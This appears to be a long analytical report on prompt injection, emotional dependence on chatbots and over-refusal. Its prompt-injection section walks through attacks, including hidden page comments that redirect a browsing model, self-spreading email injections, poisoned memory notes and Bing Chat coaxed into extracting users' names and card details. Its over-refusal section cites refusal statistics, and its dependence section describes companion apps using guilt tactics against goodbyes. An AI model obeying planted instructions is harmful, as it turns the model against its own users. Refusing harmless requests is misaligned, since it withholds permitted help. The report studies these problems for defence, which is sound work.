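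A security engineer who knew these two problems could have inferred the attack from a one-page description of a browsing assistant. The engineer would have needed to know that the model takes instructions as ordinary text, that strangers can write some of that text, and that software acts on the model's output. The engineer could not have inferred how often a model would comply. Early models did not always do so. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) tried six wordings of one direct attack on a GPT-3 model, and two failed. But anyone with a model and a test page could have measured how often the attack worked in an afternoon.

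### A browsing model in 2021

OpenAI had such a model by December 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching Bing, following links and quoting what it found. The team considered the dangers of live web access, and its main example was a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. It judged this risk very low because WebGPT could only send search queries and follow existing links. It also argued that developers of more capable models should carry a heavier burden of proof before connecting them to the web.

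That discussion covered only the dangers the model posed to the web. Nakano and colleagues didn't mention that a web page could give the model instructions. They did report that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, so they knew that bad text could get into its answers, but they treated this as a problem of accuracy. John Schulman, who helped lead the project, also co-wrote the 2021 research programme that warned of attackers planting poisoned text online for future models to train on. It seems that nobody connected these two closely related ideas.

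*Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of attacks on AI agents, judged that WebGPT was easily susceptible to "goal hijacking", in which inserted text replaces the model's task, and had no defence against it. The survey based this on an analysis of WebGPT's design, which supports the view that the attack could have been discovered from the design alone. But it appeared almost two years after the attack had become well known. WebGPT could do little harm, since it had no access to anyone's email and could not fill in forms, but an attacker could have corrupted its answers, which would have been enough to demonstrate the attack.

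### From a private report to a public prank

The first known report of prompt injection concerned the direct kind. Preamble, an AI safety start-up, emailed OpenAI about it on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and called the flaw "command injection". Its staff had found it while using a GPT-3 model to sort text into categories.

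Preamble made the report public only on 22 September, when the attack was already in the news. The next day, its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). A company that works on AI safety has an interest in being first, so the claim needs some independent support. Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022) provide it in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*. They submitted the paper on 5 September, about a week before the publicity began, and it mentions a report to the OpenAI team that hosted GPT-3.

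The paper also shows that the discovery took little equipment. The researchers asked models to classify an item, then added a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and give a wrong label. In the published example, GPT-3 preferred the wrong label to the right one by nearly 14 percentage points. They then tried 40 such prompts on three older models that anyone could download. The attack worked on BERT 42.5% of the time and on RoBERTa and ALBERT 67.5% of the time. The GPT-3 result is better evidence, because the three older models fill gaps in sentences and had no training in following instructions, so they may have copied a nearby word.

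The public learned of the problem in September 2022, when the data researcher Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an order to ignore the request and print a taunt, and it printed the taunt. It did so even when he warned in the prompt that the text might contain tricks. On 12 September Willison proposed the name "prompt injection".

Three days later, pranksters on Twitter were manipulating a GPT-3 bot run by the job site Remoteli.io. The bot replied cheerfully to tweets about remote work, and people discovered that they could give it new instructions in a tweet. They got it to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer and to talk of overthrowing the president. Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack*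 (2022).

In hindsight, the attack on the bot was close to indirect prompt injection, because strangers wrote the text that overrode the task its operator had set. But the only harm was to the operator's reputation, and observers drew a narrow lesson. Willison told Ars Technica that the flaw probably doesn't matter if the only person who sees a tool's output is the person using it. That is true of someone attacking their own chatbot, but badly wrong for a person whose assistant has just read a stranger's web page.

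This remark is the best evidence that the indirect attack was not obvious. Willison had named the problem, explained its cause and compared it with SQL injection, but still did not describe the dangerous version that week. Selvi came closer in December, tracing the flaw to the joining of instructions and data and describing software that acts on a model's answer, such as a filter for hate speech. But in all of Selvi's examples, the attacker typed directly into the system.

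### What Greshake's team tried before Bing Chat

Kai Greshake and colleagues brought together the ideas behind indirect prompt injection in a paper they posted online in February 2023. Microsoft had announced a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot earlier that month, and some users already had access. The order in which these events became public could suggest that the product came first and led to the discovery.

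Comparing the paper's first version with a later one shows otherwise. In the first, the team wrote that it could not check whether current systems were vulnerable because it lacked access to a wide range of real products. Instead, it had built its own test applications from a common open-source library and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered through its paid API. These applications had tools for searching, fetching pages, reading email and keeping notes.

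One application answered questions about Albert Einstein from a mock Wikipedia article. The team had added a comment to the article, hidden from readers, that made the model look up a second page with longer instructions. The model then answered in a pirate accent, a harmless sign that the attack had worked. In another test, an email assistant read a message and sent copies to everyone in a small address book, so the attack could spread from one assistant to the next. The team also got an assistant to save the rogue instruction in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until it consulted the notes, and then the attacker controlled it again.

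The planted text could be very short, making up only 1.8% of the model's input in one successful test. But the attacks were unreliable, and the team acknowledged that models often lost track of the attacker's goal. The team expected better models to follow such instructions more faithfully, and they soon did.

Greshake told Vice that the team gained access to Bing Chat only after releasing the paper. The paper's later version reports attacks on Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, a more capable model. Many of the prompts worked on the first try, and the team left its spelling mistakes in them to show how little skill the attack required. The attacks succeeded even though Bing Chat seemed to filter its inputs and outputs.

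The Bing demonstration used a feature that let the chatbot see the page open in the user's browser. *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate* explains that the user did not have to ask about the page. Invisible text on it made the chatbot try to trick the user into revealing their name, and then pass the name to an attacker. In another test, the chatbot offered to place an order and asked for a credit card number. The team used pages it had prepared and did not plant anything where other people's assistants might find it. Willison drew attention to the demonstration on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* and called the design "a huge recipe for trouble".

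Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of its Edge browser and that it was taking action to protect customers. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on the website that hosted the demonstration, but this did not fix the underlying vulnerability.

Both versions of the paper demonstrate the problem, but neither gives a success rate. The team explained that chat sessions vary too much for a simple count.

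### A product, or only the plan for one?

Greshake's team did not need Bing Chat to find the attack, but it did need a model good enough to follow instructions, which OpenAI had released through its API. The team also ran small tests on ChatGPT and on GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. The first version of its paper cites Microsoft's announcement of Bing Chat, so the team knew about the planned product, which gave it a reason to look for the attack.

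OpenAI had built a model that read web pages by December 2021, and it had Preamble's report by May 2022. Anyone there who put the two together could have run the Einstein test more than nine months before Greshake's team published. Perhaps different people knew about the model and the report. Preamble's email was about misclassified text, and whoever opened it may never have worked on browsing. No public record shows what OpenAI did with the report, so staff may also have seen the danger and kept quiet.

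Defenders of public release can fairly reply that outsiders found the direct attack because they could use GPT-3. Preamble, Goodside and Willison all worked outside OpenAI, and Willison was building software with the model at the time. People with a background in security recognized an old kind of flaw that the model's developers had not described in public. This is evidence that letting outsiders use a model helps find its faults.

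A few dozen outside security engineers with access to GPT-3 would probably have found the same thing, though, and OpenAI could have invited them without opening the model to everyone. The attacks on the Twitter bot mainly publicized what Preamble had reported four months earlier. Bing Chat showed that the attack also worked on a finished product with filters and a stronger model. Microsoft's own staff could have discovered that before the preview with one test page and a copy of the company's browser.

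This case fits the second reading of "surfaced only through use", because researchers had the attack working on test applications before they confirmed it under real conditions on a released product. The confirmation was useful but took very little effort once they had access.

### Who plants instructions on the web

No laboratory could have determined in 2023 how often anyone would use the attack, or for what purpose, because attackers had little reason to plant instructions until enough assistants were reading the web.

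In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They checked the 27,860 matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the attack, and found that 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to about 15,400.

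Website owners, rather than hackers, had placed 80.6% of the instructions in the archive, often in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and a browser does not display. Another 17.6% came from people who had supplied content such as job adverts, and only 1.8% came from users' comments. About 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI, about 3,000 to expose AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. The most common instruction was to produce a list of random numbers.

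Greshake's team had imagined thieves using the technique, but these figures mostly show publishers using it against bots. The researchers had foreseen the technique, but only real use could show who would adopt it, which is similar to what OpenAI learned from GPT-3's customers. The figures may still understate malicious use, because a search for known phrases misses new ones, and a public archive contains no private email or shared documents, where a thief targeting a particular victim would put the instruction.

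Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarize pages containing planted instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure, presumably because the structure showed that the instruction came from a comment or a hidden field. A developer could find this easy improvement without any users.

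In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It searched for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each was out of place, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, requests for AI tools to add helpful context, attempts to promote a business, and traps meant to waste a bot's time by sending it to a page that never finishes loading. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and the one it published looked like an author's experiment. Some pages contained instructions for an AI assistant to delete every file on the user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work as written.

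Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. Researchers had published working methods of data theft in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them on the public web, where researchers were well ahead of criminals. Google expects that to change as assistants become more capable and attackers use AI to cut their costs.

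Neither study counted victims. A page that contains an instruction harms nobody until an assistant with something to lose reads it and obeys.

### Defences and the Claude browser pilot

Willison worried in 2022 that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough in security, because attackers look for the other 1%. If a second model inspects the text for attacks, the text can include instructions aimed at that model too. Greshake's team described a related dilemma, in which a simple filter may miss an instruction that is written in code or disguised, while a filter capable of interpreting the instruction may also follow it.

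Selvi had hoped that several imperfect defences together would make a harmful attack nearly impossible. Anthropic has followed this approach with Claude in Chrome, a tool that lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms in a person's browser, using the person's logins. Anthropic trains the model on a growing library of attacks. Detectors called probes scan each incoming page or email and warn Claude about suspicious text. A classifier also compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks it if they don't match. This last check avoids part of the dilemma, because it can stop an attack without recognising the attacker's words. For example, if the user asked for a summary, the classifier can stop Claude from forwarding the inbox, whatever led Claude to try.

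In August 2026 Anthropic reported the following success rates for attacks written by professional red-teamers:

| Model | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None added | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Probes, the best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None added | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

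The rates without added safeguards cover only attacks that reached the model, since Claude sometimes never opens the page containing the injection. Better training seems to account for much of the improvement, because Opus 5 without added safeguards did far better than Opus 4.5 with them. The older probes made almost no difference against these attacks. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

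A rate of 0.3% would be excellent for an ordinary fault, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the formula for rare failures would give these chances of at least one success:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent. An attack that fails once may fail every time, in which case the table overstates the risk, but a skilled attacker also learns from each failure, which would make the table understate it. The zeros are also hard to interpret because Anthropic did not report how many attacks it ran. No successes in 300 attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 1%. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous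 approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says indirect prompt injection is not a problem that anyone will "solve" and move on from.

The 2026 figures come from a new test because the old one was no longer informative. Anthropic had developed the old test for the launch of the browser pilot in 2025. By August 2026, no attack in it succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers. When no attack succeeds against any model, a test can't show which model is safer or whether a new defence helps, and a company could keep reporting perfect results while attackers improved. Anthropic therefore replaced the test with one that used stronger attacks. Without added safeguards, no attack in the old test succeeded against Opus 5, but 3.8% of those that reached the model in the new test did.

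Anthropic began with a pilot to test the product while strengthening its defences, then took about a year to open the product to all paying customers. Anthropic already knew about prompt injection, so the problem was not discovered through the pilot. The pilot did give the company a reason to build the first test and a supply of real browsing to monitor. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library it uses to train later models. The company also became confident enough to let Claude take many actions without asking the user first, which makes any attack that gets through more dangerous.

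The attacks in the library come from Anthropic's automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. Only the monitoring depends on deployment, and the harder test that replaced the old one came from the red-teamers. Anthropic has not said how many attacks in the library came from real use, or whether any of those were of a kind its paid attackers had missed.

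## Emotional dependence: can it be studied without ordinary use?

Of the six problems, emotional dependence seems the hardest to study without ordinary use, although the first warning came from a university laboratory in the 1960s. A tester can try a prompt injection in an afternoon, because a single email can carry it. Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to form, and it depends on the person as well as the model. A test set that includes a lonely person's messages can't show how that person is living after a year of sending them.

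### ELIZA and Replika

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held simple typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the reply might be a question about how long they had been unhappy.

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He told this story in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he also described an obstacle that researchers still face. When he suggested storing users' conversations with ELIZA so that he could examine them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

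Users of Replika, an app launched in 2017 in which people create a chatbot friend or partner, provided better evidence of dependence than people who confided in a program for only a few minutes. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Some users felt that the chatbot had needs of its own and that they had to look after it. According to a summary of the study in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users found the chatbot intimate, understanding and always present, and reported an intense sense of loss when the company changed it.

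Forum posts can't show how common such feelings are, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to post. But this description was much more specific than the DeepMind team's 2021 remarks about misplaced trust. A developer who read it could have asked regular users how they would feel if their chatbot changed or disappeared.

Luka, the company that owns Replika, learned how attached some users were to their AI companions in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play from the app. Italy's data protection authority had recently ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Users complained that their companions had turned cold overnight. Many described grief, and the moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The next month, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

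OpenAI had also seen signs of attachment in its own tests. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it reported that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it. One told the model that this was their last day together. OpenAI said it would study the matter further.

### How dependence may form

A chatbot answers at three in the morning and doesn't get tired of a subject. It usually agrees, or at least sympathises. If it has a memory, it can ask a week later how a job interview went, and anyone who starts again elsewhere has to explain everything again. A friend may do all of this too, but seldom at all hours and without wanting something in return.

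*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes one path to dependence in users' own words. Participants told a chatbot about their problems, received support, and returned for more. Some came to depend on its advice. One felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else.

That participant's remark points to a possible vicious circle. A lonely person gets some relief from a chatbot and so has less reason to call a friend. The friendship weakens, and the chatbot becomes more important. This is hard to study because lonely people would probably use chatbots more even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. Researchers who survey users only once will find that the heaviest users are lonelier, whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

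Loneliness can also be a poor sign of dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. A developer that measured only loneliness would count these people as a success.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics significantly increased how long people kept chatting. An auditor can find this kind of design fault without waiting for anyone to become dependent, by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times.

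### What OpenAI and MIT measured

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a study of ordinary ChatGPT use and a linked randomised trial, which assigned participants to different versions by chance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first and summarises the second.

To study ordinary use, the team had a language model label more than 3 million conversations, without any person reading them, for signs such as loneliness, requests for support or the use of pet names. The team concentrated on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them rarely showed most of these signs, but a small number, whom an average over all users would have hidden, showed them in more than half of their conversations.

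In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones, so voice seemed to be the problem. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to speak or type, voice users did not clearly show more emotion. The earlier difference probably arose because people who wanted emotional contact chose voice. A company with only the records of ordinary use might have spent months making the voice less human, with little benefit.

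*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked each to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

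The most widely quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more, though the link was weak. Longer use correlated with a decline in socialising (r = −0.217), but each accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the other. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how people had felt at the start, but this doesn't account for later events. Someone who lost a job in the second week, for example, might have both talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer friends.

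The evidence comparing voice with text is stronger. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned to either voice than among those assigned to text, though this advantage disappeared at high levels of use. But the voices also made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text), so adjusting for time removes part of the voices' effect.

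Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely by the end, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. The researchers also took their first measurement of dependence after a week of use, too late to detect any that formed in the first few days. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every night.

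### Why a trial of 1,000 people is too small

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

If every participant in a trial had a 0.15% chance of being such a person, the formula for rare failures would give these results:

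| People | Expected number affected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 109 (average group in the trial) | 0.16 | 15% |
| 981 (everyone who finished) | 1.5 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 150 | almost 100% |
| 400 million | 600,000 | almost 100% |

Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 400 million in early 2025. A trial of a thousand people would include one or two heavily attached users, too few for a useful comparison, while ChatGPT would have more than half a million.

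A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford a larger trial. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new version doubles the rate, from 0.15% to 0.3%. They would need about 15,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At the $100 that OpenAI and MIT paid each person who finished, payments would total just over $3 million.

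Researchers can also recruit from groups that are more likely to become dependent, instead of choosing people at random. In the 2025 trial, people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end. If 5% of such a group were heavily attached, a sample of a thousand would include about 50 of them. Researchers don't have to wait for extreme cases either, since they can measure small changes on a scale of dependence. The arithmetic is a good argument against a small trial of average users, but a much weaker one against trials in general.

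OpenAI's estimate is uncertain. The company warned that even an accurate test for something rare can flag more unaffected people than affected ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users, the false alarms would equal about two-thirds of the published figure. The estimate also covers only signs of attachment in a single week. It doesn't show how many people were harmed by the attachment, or whether ChatGPT caused it.

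Anthropic's figures count conversations instead of people, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Someone with one worrying conversation in a hundred counts as an affected user, even though only 1% of that person's conversations are worrying. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations on Claude.ai were emotional in purpose, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Most of the other emotional conversations were requests for advice or coaching, which need not involve dependence. Anthropic's later disempowerment study, *Who's in Charge?*, covered about 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand.

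### Evidence from newer trials

The best evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment comes from a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned each of more than 3,500 participants to one version. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more intention to seek AI companionship. Wanting something more while liking it less is a familiar pattern in addiction research. A month of use brought no clear benefit to people's emotional or social health.

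This shows that researchers can detect the early stages of dependence in a month, using volunteers and an unreleased model. But attachment that grows over four weeks may fade soon afterward.

Other results are less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A habit is not an emotional need, but the comparison shows how many return visits may come from routine. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, sycophantic chatbots left people only slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

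Longer observational studies tend to find worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people. That fits the vicious circle described above, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people whose friendships are failing turn to AI. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies that associate companion use with more loneliness on average, and others that found less loneliness. Trials are better at ruling out the simpler explanation, while observational studies are better at following people for long enough. No published study seems to have done both well so far.

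### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users objected that the new model was worse for their work, and others wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, and wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology.

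OpenAI had some reason to expect this. The Replika episode had happened two and a half years earlier. OpenAI had also surveyed users for its study with MIT in November 2024, nine months before it withdrew the model. Those users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. The survey did not show how strong the reaction would be, perhaps because people find it hard to predict how they will feel about losing something.

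OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, and many of them had kept using GPT-4o even though OpenAI itself had found the model's April 2025 update too sycophantic. Their loyalty shows that a developer can't treat a change of model as purely technical, and that fixing a fault may hurt the users most exposed to it. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o harmed them, since people also grieve for things that were good for them.

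A trial could have found some of this dependence without hundreds of millions of users. Researchers could have given a few hundred volunteers a chatbot for three months, replaced it with a different one and asked how they felt. A trial of that size would not have revealed how many people would organise to get a model back.

### The lawsuits

The deaths of several young people have drawn more public attention to the subject than any study has. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year, and she alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependency. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. AFP's *Google,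 Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the settlements also covered families' suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements do not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction and planned to keep it running. State regulators were opposing the sale ahead of a court hearing that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

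OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

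Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge brought this case together with about a dozen others. Lawyers told the court in July that the number could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Florida sued in June, and eight other states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. These are allegations, and many of the suits concern suicide, delusions or violence more than dependence.

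If the cases go to trial, they may produce evidence that no researcher could get. Lawyers can demand internal messages and complete chat histories, which would show what the company knew and how a relationship with a chatbot developed over months. But a court decides whether one person's death had a particular cause, not how often chatbots make people dependent. Like the people who post on a forum, the people who sue also aren't a random sample of users.

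These lawsuits put pressure on the companies that make the chatbots, unlike the sanctions for invented citations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including those for long conversations. Two months later, it added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. OpenAI had been studying the subject since at least 2024, so the lawsuits did not start its research. The timing suggests that they helped prompt the new tests, though OpenAI has not said so.

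### Could researchers ethically produce dependence?

To prove that a chatbot causes severe dependence, researchers would have to give it to people who might become severely dependent and withhold it from similar people. Lonely or depressed volunteers would be the most informative, but they are also the people an ethics board would most want to protect. A trial that leaves them out may find a reassuring result only because it excluded the people most at risk. Consent is also harder than usual, because volunteers normally have the right to leave at any time but may not want to once they have become dependent.

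A trial can still expose people to a version that might increase attachment if nobody yet knows whether it does, the volunteers understand the risk, and the researchers watch for early signs of dependence and stop in time. Kirk and colleagues' trial roughly fits this description. Such a trial can show whether the version raises or lowers attachment without letting anyone reach the kind of harm that leads families to sue, but researchers then have to infer the severe cases from mild ones.

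Researchers could also try to reduce dependence that already exists. They could recruit heavy users of a released chatbot and give half of them a version that encourages contact with friends and family. If those users became less attached and no worse off, that would be good evidence that the chatbot's design matters, and nobody would have had to make them dependent first. Economists have used a similar method with Facebook, paying people to stop using it for four weeks. A break from a companion chatbot could itself hurt, as Replika's users found, so changing the chatbot gradually would be safer than taking it away. The study would require a released product, because it needs existing heavy users, but the new version wouldn't have to be public.

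Tests without human volunteers avoid the ethical problem. In *CoMPASS*, a simulated user withdraws from other people over many messages and comes to treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. The benchmark measures whether the chatbot encourages this. OpenAI's tests are similar and use more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 50% of the time, and the October version did so 97% of the time. OpenAI could have built such a test in 2024, when its testers first showed signs of attachment to GPT-4o.

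These tests assess only the model's answers. A chatbot may encourage someone to see friends, and that person may still talk to no one else. Clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is also partly a matter of opinion.

Ordinary use was needed most to learn how many people become attached and what happens to them over a year or more. A developer could run a year-long trial but might replace the model before the results came in. GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for only about 15 months. Records of ordinary use are therefore hard to do without, and Phang and colleagues showed that a company can study them without having anyone read the conversations. They also wrote that users should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. Ordinary product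 tests do not always meet that standard. OpenAI and MIT needed an ethics board's approval to give an engaging voice to a few hundred paid volunteers, but no such board had to approve the GPT-4o update that reached ChatGPT's users a month later.

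## Over-refusal: how the cost of refusing harmless requests became visible

People notice an over-refusal as soon as it happens, whereas emotional dependence can take months to develop. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and gets a lecture on violence knows that the chatbot has made a mistake. Developers therefore hear about over-refusal soon after they release a model, but Anthropic and Meta had both found it in their own models before users complained.

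*OR-Bench* (2024), a large set of test questions by Cui and colleagues, gives two examples of requests that a model should answer. One is a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and the other is from a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper's question is harder to judge because the same answer would help a thief.

### Why models refuse too much

When people rate a model's replies, they can easily see that instructions for a bomb deserve a low score. They mark down needless refusals less reliably, because a needless refusal looks dull but safe. Much of the data for safety training also comes from people trying to provoke the model, and refusing them is nearly always right.

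Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's training data contains 1,000 requests with the word "kill" and that 950 of them are malicious. Refusing all 1,000 would be right 95% of the time. But if programmers then use the model, and 95% of their requests with that word are about stopping programs, refusing them all would be wrong 95% of the time.

*XSTest* (2023), an earlier test suite by Röttger and colleagues, attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words and phrases. One version of Meta's Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as "not meaningful". According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training that makes a model reject more toxic requests may also make it reject many more harmless ones that look like them.

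Single words don't explain every refusal. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They often discussed why the rule might not deserve to be obeyed but still declined to help. Some of those refusals are defensible, since a model usually has only the user's word that a rule is unjust.

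A refusal can also come from a classifier that screens requests separately from the chat model. If that classifier blocks harmless requests, retraining the chat model will not stop it from doing so.

### Fifty wrong blocks for each right one

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter will be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the filter would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 50 wrong blocks for each right one.

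If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the number of wrong blocks for each right one is

*f*(1 − *h*) / (*t* × *h*)

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks for each right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
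| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

All the rows assume that the filter catches 99% of harmful requests. Raising that to 100% would hardly change the ratios.

A filter that blocks 50 harmless requests for each harmful one is still worth having if answering a harmful request does more than about 50 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true of a filter against biological weapons, but probably not of one against rude jokes.

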